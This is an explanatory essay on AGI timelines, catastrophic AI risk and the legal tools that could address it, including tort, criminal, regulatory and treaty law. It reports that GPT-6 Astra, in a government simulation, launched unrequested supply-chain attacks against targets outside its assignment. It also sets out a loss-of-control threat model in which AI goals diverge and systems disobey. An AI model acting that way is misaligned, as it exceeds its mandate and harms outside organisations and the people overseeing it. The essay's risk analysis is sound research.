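# Catastrophic AI Risk and the Law: Whether AGI Could Soon Cause Mass Harm, and What Legal Institutions Can Do

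## What the dispute is about, and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. There is no agreed definition more exact than this, but several leading AI companies say they aim to build one. Some researchers, company heads and legal scholars think that these companies may succeed within a few years, that the result could kill or ruin a very large number of people, and that the law is not equipped to prevent this. Others reject some or all of these claims.

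Salib and Goldstein (2024), a law professor and a philosopher, made an early version of the claim for lawyers in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*. They wrote that every leading AI company is racing toward AGI, that systems near that threshold will be increasingly able to cause catastrophes without a human directing them, and that rules against human misuse of AI will therefore not be enough. The longer article they drew on, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, adds that existing law "will actively make things worse". Statements from 2026 are blunter. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until this year. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the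 alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin 2026), he sees a risk that a swarm of AI models will try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and perhaps succeed. Such estimates are judgements, since there is no record of past cases from which to calculate them.

### Three questions that come apart

The claim combines the questions of whether AGI could arrive soon, whether it could cause mass harm, and whether legal institutions can do anything about it. Someone can answer yes to one without having to answer yes to the next.

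When AGI will arrive, whether AI will cause mass harm, and whether lawyers should start preparing are separate questions. Someone can be sure that AGI is thirty years away and still fear a catastrophe next year, because much of the danger does not depend on AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic and one that can run cyber campaigns against power grids. Someone else can expect AGI by 2028 and expect it to cure diseases without causing mass harm. A third person can be undecided on timing and still want lawyers to start work. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) grants that there are compelling reasons to doubt that anyone can build superintelligent agents, then examines how they would affect legal institutions.

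People who think AGI is coming soon and is dangerous disagree about what the law should do. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants a ban now, without waiting for another warning shot, meaning a smaller harm that reveals the possibility of a much larger one. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down. Salib and Goldstein would let AGI systems own property and make contracts, because they think trading partners have less reason to attack each other. President Trump treats AI as a contest with China and wants the companies to regulate themselves, according to TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off*. Someone who believes the technology is powerful and near could also reach that conclusion.

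### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI differ enough to change the answer to how soon it could arrive. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This economic test does not specify how much "most" is, and it does not exclude physical work. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, "generally smarter than humans".

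Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI when its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They score it on ten abilities, each worth ten points, taken from a classification that psychologists built from about a century of test results: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the method matters more here than the scores. Yoshua Bengio, who warns of catastrophe, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims that AGI is close, are both co-authors, which suggests that the two sides can at least agree on how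 to measure AGI. However, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists validated these tests on people, and that it is an open question whether the adapted items measure the same property in a machine.

A third definition, also based on jobs, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and of forecasters with strong track records. It requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

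In one hypothetical case, a company in 2028 rents out a system that works for a week at a time without supervision. It beats human workers at programming, bookkeeping, engineering design and, when connected to robots, enough other jobs to make up 60% of paid work. It is a mediocre trial lawyer. It learns nothing from experience, and each morning it starts again from notes it left in a file.

This system is AGI under OpenAI's charter. It is not AGI under the psychological definition, because it scores zero on memory storage and so can reach 90% at best. Hendrycks and colleagues regard the notes file as a workaround that hides a missing ability. The system also fails the Forecasting Research Institute's test, because it can't match a top trial lawyer. If the company gave it a real memory and it then passed all ten parts of the psychological test, it would still fail the Institute's test, since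 matching a well-educated adult is not enough to match a top trial lawyer. If the company instead improved the workaround until the system excelled at every desk job at a reasonable price, it would pass the Institute's test but fail the psychological one. (Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that such workarounds can handle tasks that need weeks of accumulated context, so this last system may never exist.) The definitions therefore can't be ranked from easiest to hardest to meet, and a forecast of AGI in 2028 can be compatible with one of 2050 if they use different definitions. The 2050 date is the median among the Institute's experts who were asked to assume that AGI arrives this century.

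### Other terms for powerful AI and for large harms

Superintelligence is an AI system that generally outperforms people at cognitive tasks, which is roughly how Kolt uses the word. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve it for a system that *greatly* exceeds people in virtually all domains. They describe how an AI that can do all of AI research by itself could lead to such a system, by producing better AI systems that could then produce even better ones. In political news the word may have a broader meaning, because President Trump uses it as another name for AI in general, as Common Dreams notes in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

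Transformative AI is AI whose impact on society would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, regardless of how it performs on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute measures something similar with a scale that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is no longer one.

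Harms need separate terms for their size and their cause. Catastrophic harm affects very many people or is very costly, and statutes set their own numerical thresholds for it. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers the first of these, events that kill all or almost all humans. A world in which people survive under a tyranny that nobody can ever remove would be an example of the second. A pandemic that kills ten million people is catastrophic but not existential, and the difference matters greatly to lawyers because courts would still exist afterward.

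Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Misalignment means that the system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system that is pursuing such goals. Misuse or misalignment could cause a blackout, but only misuse involves a human culprit with a motive.

### The kinds of law that matter

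Suppose that an AI agent, while testing the security of one company's network, breaks into a hospital's systems and patients die.

Tort law lets the families sue whoever caused the harm. Usually they must prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay even if he was careful. A court can award compensation and sometimes punitive damages, which are extra money meant to punish or deter. These remedies are limited by what the defendant can pay. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay judgment-proof, and enough deaths would make any company judgment-proof. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes tort suits that families have already brought, alleging that chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides.

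In criminal law, the state prosecutes and can imprison. For serious crimes, the prosecutor normally has to prove the accused's state of mind, such as intent or recklessness. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the prosecutor in the hospital case needs a human or a company to charge, and perhaps nobody intended the harm. Kolt notes that recent AI statutes in California and New York address this gap by referring to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.

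In regulation, a legislature sets duties by statute, and an agency typically fills in the details, inspects and fines. US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, by Curl and Rozenshtein's count, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI systems. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Such duties accomplish little if no one can see whether a company keeps them, or if the agency has no money and no engineers. Curl and Rozenshtein also cite research on crime showing that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. Older laws not written for AI apply as well. Curl's *AI Policy and the Legal System* lists competition law and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal statute against hacking, which anyone investigating the hospital case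 would consider early.

A constitution limits all of this. In the United States, the First Amendment protects free speech, and federal courts have used it to block election-deepfake laws in Hawaii and California by injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. The US Constitution also divides power between the federal government and the states, so even a sensible rule can be invalid if the wrong legislature passes it.

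Treaties are relevant because the agent's developer may be in another country. A treaty binds the governments that join it, but no police force enforces it. Curl and Rozenshtein cite nuclear weapons as a danger that has no good defence and so has to be managed through non-proliferation treaties and deterrence. For AI, they advise strengthening defences where possible, because limits on dangerous capabilities are hard to enforce and tend to restrict useful ones too.

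### Before the harm or after it

Ex ante rules, such as licensing and compulsory tests before release, apply before harm happens. Ex post rules impose punishment or damages afterwards. Tort law awards damages after harm but can also help prevent it, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them.

Curl and Rozenshtein describe the tradeoff between ex ante and ex post rules. Ex ante rules are more valuable when harm can't be undone or happens too fast for a court to respond. But they require lawmakers to predict the harm, and lawmakers may forbid too much when a technology has so many uses. Ex post rules let society learn from real cases, but the first victims suffer the harm and then have to bring slow, costly lawsuits. Developers bear the cost of ex ante rules first and usually pass it on to customers.

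The possibility of catastrophe is a problem both for waiting until harm occurs and for regulating in advance. If the first case is also the last, nobody can learn from it, which is a strong reason to act in advance. But nobody has ever observed such a harm, so the prediction that an ex ante rule depends on is least reliable here. Much of the legal disagreement about AGI depends on which of these two problems a writer finds more worrying.

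### Four camps

Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain coined the term "AI triad" for the three groups into which experts on AI governance tend to fall, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Age of AI Anxiety and the Hope of Democratic Resistance*. Curl has expanded the triad into a grid of four groups. One axis is whether AI will be good or bad, and the other is whether it is unprecedented (a "machine god", in his shorthand) or has precedents such as the internet.

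| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Unprecedented** | Accelerationists | Safetyists |
| **Precedented** | Normalists | Sceptics |

Accelerationists expect AI to improve human life dramatically. A critic in Helena's *Charting a Third Way for AI* says they oppose regulation because they think the coming breakthroughs in medicine and elsewhere are too important to interrupt. Safetyists put the risk of catastrophe or extinction first. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a pure example of this view. MIRI's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Sceptics, as the Berkman Klein Center's *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes them, doubt the grand claims about both AI's benefits and its dangers, and want attention on present harms, such as systems that replicate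 human biases.

The normalists take their name from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their use of "normal" includes major technologies such as electricity. In Curl's summary, they hold that a technology changes society at the speed of adoption, which is slower than the speed of invention, and that the outside world limits what even a very clever system can do, for instance in forecasting or persuasion. Their legal advice follows from these views, and Curl and Rozenshtein class them as supporters of an ex post approach that reduces uncertainty and makes society more resilient.

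Sceptics and safetyists can both vote for an AI bill but want it to do different things. Accelerationists and normalists can both oppose a licence for frontier models, accelerationists because they expect AI to be so powerful and normalists because they expect it to spread slowly enough for people to adapt. Individuals fit the cells badly. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work helped to found the field, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams, but TechRadar reports that he says he is no "doomer" and that AI could make a better future. The grid also has no axis for time, so it puts a safetyist who expects superintelligence in 2027 in the same cell as one who expects it in 2060, though the two would want very different laws this year.

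## Whether AGI could arrive within a few years

The usual argument that AGI could arrive within a few years has four premises. The first is that AI capabilities are rising fast, and the second is that the tests showing this rise measure the ability to do real work. The third is that companies will keep finding the chips, electricity and money to sustain the rise. The fourth is that AI systems will do more and more of AI research, which will speed up progress. If the fourth premise is false, the argument still works, but AGI would arrive later. If the second is false, the trend is evidence of little besides higher test scores in the future.

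### How fast capabilities are rising

Most people who argue from a trend use the one measured by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

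METR hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. For most tasks, METR uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. It then gives each AI agent six tries at every task and fits a logistic curve to the results, which runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR points out in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% is an average over tasks of similar length, and an agent's success rate can vary widely among them. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded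 every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the main points in the series up to February 2026. The last row comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
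| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The original paper estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The new doubling time was 196 days over the whole series, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The 89-day figure is the least certain because it is based on the fewest models. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The 89-day figure predates the correction, so it is probably a little too short.

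The best objection to this premise is that METR's measurements are least reliable for the longest tasks, where the rise looks steepest. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 in its January set and relied on estimates for the rest. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

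Other measures are strong evidence that AI capabilities are rising generally, even if the exact speed is uncertain. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked which curve best predicted data it had held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

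That could have been a single jump, but OpenAI has since published perplexity scores, which measure a different part of training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and it mostly reflects pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi interprets the scores as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are nearly three years apart, so almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Pretraining then began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small sample of text.

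### What the doubling time does to the date

If the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, it would have to double 3.8 times to reach a working month (167 hours) and 7.4 times to reach a working year (2,000 hours). The wait for each is the number of doublings, log₂(target ÷ 12), multiplied by the doubling time.

| Target | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Working month | May 2027 | April 2028 |
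| Working year | July 2028 | May 2030 |

The two rates give dates that differ by eleven months for the nearer target and almost two years for the further one. The starting point matters about as much. Every date in the table would be later if the true value in February was 5 hours and earlier if it was 66 hours, with a gap between the two cases of 15 months at the faster rate and 26 at the slower. Even a system that could do a year's programming unaided would not count as AGI under a definition that requires long-term memory or skill at every desk job.

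### Whether the tests track real work

Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* says that the main weakness of these systems is unreliability, which a graph of tasks completed half the time does not address. At 80% success, Claude Mythos Preview's horizon falls to about four hours. METR replies that the 80% trend has much the same slope as the 50% trend. If so, a stricter standard delays the dates but does not stop horizons from growing. But nobody has measured the horizon at 99%, which would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

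The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer can score all of them, that none involves working with or against other agents, and that very few penalize a mistake. He also thinks METR's sample of human workers is too small and too biased to support the conclusions people draw. METR concedes much of this. Its workers start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire would, so an employee who knows it might finish an eight-hour task in much less time. Agents also performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of checking it automatically. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR looked at other fields, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends, though the time horizons themselves differed greatly in length.

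Until recently this dispute had little data from real workplaces. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI agents. He finds that the agents can handle real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths, or horizons, 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend would predict.

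A constant gap would only postpone the dates. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 20 months at the faster rate and 35 at the slower. A widening gap would matter more, because it would mean that both doubling times are too short for real work. But the evidence for widening covers five months at one company, and OpenAI's figures for longer tasks show a different pattern. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that its agents' unaided success rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI cautions that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers give the agents.

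AI agents are quickly getting better at long tasks, but they still fail at them more often than not and can dependably do only short ones. The quick improvement matters more when a person checks every result, while dependability matters more for an AI system that would replace that person.

### Whether compute, power and money will hold out

Training and running larger models costs more each year, and so far income has kept up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he had data for. Investors may provide more money. In November, Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest public share offering ever, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development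 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR examined Anthropic's internal data that autumn and saw no convincing evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms would slow the company within twelve months. METR added that its view had changed during the work and that it might be missing something.

Growth at this rate can't go on for long. Eight-fold annual growth would multiply revenue by 512 in three years, and power stations and chip factories take years to build, however much revenue is available. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If they are right, progress should slow when spending growth does. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute was not the cause, but spending on experiments, data and staff could still have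 been. The premise looks fairly safe for a year, but a forecast of AGI in 2029 requires it to hold for three.

### AI that speeds up AI research

METR's work at Anthropic is the closest outsiders have come to measuring how much AI is speeding up its own development. Its staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main calculation: since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of an Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts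 for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Anthropic had made a more modest claim in August, writing in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. In a private version that METR read, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The August and November findings therefore conflict less than they seem to, and METR also had scores from newer, unreleased models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

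There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the figure of two. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The drop matters because Naam thinks much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. OpenAI's models show a much smaller change. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), they have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, while Epoch estimates that the field has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. The public can't settle the matter from METR's evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying the details could help other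 developers go faster.

Researchers themselves report much larger gains. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model said they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats this as very weak evidence. In a METR (2026) survey on the use of AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Anthropic also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, METR researcher Kwa (2026) inferred that each researcher's output had more than doubled, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of his colleagues disagree.

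Large gains for individuals can shrink to small gains for a company because research has many steps. Suppose that agents do 80% of a project instantly and people do the other 20% at their old pace. The project then takes a fifth of the time, and improving the agents' share further can't shorten it. By OpenAI's figures, its agents succeed unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. In September, OpenAI announced in an earlier *Research acceleration* report (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Even so, agents rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though some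 said they had developed ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with an agent.

A lasting twofold speed-up would cut a doubling time of seven months to three and a half, but no further. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI has to speed up research by more than the growing difficulty of the next improvement slows it down. METR ran a small relevant experiment based on a contest in which volunteers try to train a certain language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that human labour worth about $2,500 buys a 1% gain in speed, then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already highly optimised version. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that the best two achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and that people were better value for budgets above a threshold of at most $3,300. Newer models may do better, but the result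 fits METR's judgement that AI can't yet make major contributions, by itself, to the most important parts of training a model.

METR did hear of "signs of life" there. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without people, less than a year away. That extrapolation relies on about one year of change in the rate of progress at one company, which is very little evidence. He makes a better point that informed people underestimated the acceleration. METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

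### Slow diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a different reason to expect gradual change. It separates invention (better AI methods and models), innovation (products that use them) and diffusion (people and firms changing how they work so that the products are useful). Diffusion is usually the slowest. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to rebuild their plants around the new source of power. Hospitals and banks will adopt AI more slowly than average because mistakes there can do serious harm and both are regulated.

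This is a strong argument against expecting the whole economy to change in 2028, but a much weaker one against expecting AGI that year, if AGI means a capability and not its effects. A model in a company's data centre could match people at most cognitive work before any hospital has bought it. The argument applies to capability only if progress depends on adoption, as it would if models could learn a job only from long use in real workplaces, or if developers needed the revenue from that use.

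AI companies also adopt AI exceptionally quickly. By October, OpenAI's researchers were each running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. If AI research is what speeds up AI progress, the adoption that matters is inside a handful of companies, and it takes months.

### What the forecasters are forecasting

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the best-known short timeline in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In the scenario, an AI company has a superhuman coder by early 2027, meaning a system that does all the programming in AI research better than the company's best engineers, and superintelligence follows within about a year. The group presented this as one plausible path and has since revised its forecasts. The path depends heavily on AI speeding up AI research. Zvi reads METR's finding of a twofold speed-up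 at Anthropic as several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam thinks the scenario overstates the length of real tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100.

Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, predict when a single system will pass a two-hour Turing test with expert questioners, assemble a model car from instructions, and score highly on specified tests of knowledge and programming. Their median forecast has been in the early 2030s. The median is several years earlier for a second question, which omits the model car and uses easier tests.

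The Forecasting Research Institute's expert median of 2050 is based on a much stricter definition of AGI and on the assumption that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the median would be later.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023. They gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and a 10% chance by 2027. A year earlier, the same question had produced a 50% date of 2060. When the 2023 survey asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two 2023 answers should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that the respondents had no firm date in mind.

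These dates therefore can't simply be averaged. The early ones tend to use narrower milestones and assume that AI research keeps speeding up. The late ones use stricter definitions, and the AI Impacts survey predates every reasoning model in METR's series. Anyone who treats the chance of AGI before 2030 as negligible must expect the trends of the past two years to break soon, or use a definition as strict as the Institute's. But its arrival by then isn't settled, because METR can no longer measure the trend well and the evidence for a speed-up is mostly redacted. There is a real chance of AGI within a few years, at least on the looser definitions, but nobody has good grounds for naming the year.

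## How advanced AI could cause mass harm

If AGI arrives soon, the two most debated ways it could cause mass harm are misuse and loss of control. How bad misuse could get depends on how much AI adds to what malicious people can already do, which researchers can partly measure by experiment. The risk of losing control depends on how AI systems behave when nobody is watching them closely, and several real incidents in 2026 provided evidence about that.

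### Misuse in biology

To start a pandemic, an attacker would have to choose a pathogen, obtain it or the material to make it, produce it in a laboratory, and release it so that it spreads. He has to succeed at every step, so his overall chance is the product of his chances at each. If each chance is 30%, he would succeed less than 1% of the time. If AI made one step certain and left the others unchanged, he would succeed 2.7% of the time. If it raised all four chances to 60%, he would succeed 13% of the time. An AI system that helps moderately with every step can therefore be more dangerous than one that solves a single step.

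AI clearly helps people find and understand information. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argues in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that getting everything in one answer is very different from hunting for the pieces and probably failing. He was responding to early sceptics, who said that a chatbot could tell an attacker only what a search engine would. Experiments using computer-based tasks support him. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet on biology questions and coding tasks. Accuracy was over 17% with the models and about 5% without them. The two groups did about equally well on only one test, which required long answers about virology.

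Laboratory work is harder to learn from a screen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomized trial of whether language models help novices do it. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks' experience with the relevant laboratory techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was one that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. By random assignment, 76 could use the internet but no language models, and 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

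Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% succeeded with them and 55% without, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The models were worse at choosing DNA fragments and chemicals, and often gave wrong answers. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

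This is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not turn an ordinary undergraduate into a competent virologist in eight weeks, but only weak evidence that the chatbot made no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, so more time might have widened the gap.

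The trial was easier than a real attack because participants didn't have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. But it tested only novices, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people with training can spot a wrong answer and know what to ask next. The models may therefore help a malicious biologist more than a malicious novice. The researchers warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

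Newer systems may help with more steps. Specialised AI tools for designing proteins and other biological material have usually required expertise, but RAND, a policy research institute, warns that AI agents may operate them for people who lack it. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says frontier models are becoming more useful for troubleshooting laboratory work, redesigning proteins and evading the screening of DNA orders. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Nobody seems to have repeated the Boston trial with 2026 models, so it is unknown whether they would help a novice in the laboratory.

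### Misuse through hacking

An attacker who wants to cause mass harm by hacking has to find a weakness in an important system, write code that exploits it, get in, spread to connected machines, and do damage faster than the defenders can repair it. Unlike the lab work needed to make a biological weapon, these steps all take place on computers, so an AI agent could in principle do every one of them.

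Developers' findings in 2026 are more alarming for hacking than for biology. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" risk in cybersecurity in February, as a precaution. In September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at "Critical", the top level of its framework. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other developers' models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as the models it describes. Anyone can download an open-source model and try to train it to stop refusing, so refusals offer only temporary protection.

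The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, meaning that it tampered with software on which other organisations rely. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. No one had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the assignment, so the result is evidence about loss of control as well as misuse. But the simulation had no human defenders, so these rates may not hold on real networks.

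Most computer intrusions lead to financial loss or exposed private data, not mass harm. To kill people, an attacker must disable something that keeps them alive, such as a hospital or a power grid, for long enough that staff can't work around it. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix the same weaknesses first. It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and the answer probably depends on the target, since a software company can repair a flaw within hours but a water utility with twenty-year-old equipment may never do so.

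### The argument for loss of control

In loss of control there is no human attacker, so the argument has to explain where the harmful conduct would come from. It needs four premises:

1. An AI system's goals diverge from what its developers and users intended.
2. The system acts on those goals, even against instructions.
3. It has the power to do mass harm.
4. People fail to correct or stop it in time.

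The probability of catastrophe is found by multiplying the probability of each premise, given that the earlier ones hold. A sceptic who, in June 2026, gave a 50% chance each to divergence and disobedience, and a 10% chance each to sufficient power and human failure, would have put the probability of catastrophe at 0.25%. If the incidents of that summer completely convinced him that AI systems diverge and disobey, his estimate would rise to 1%. That is a fourfold increase but still far below Irving's 50%, and all of his remaining doubt would be about whether AI systems would have enough power and whether humans would fail to correct them.

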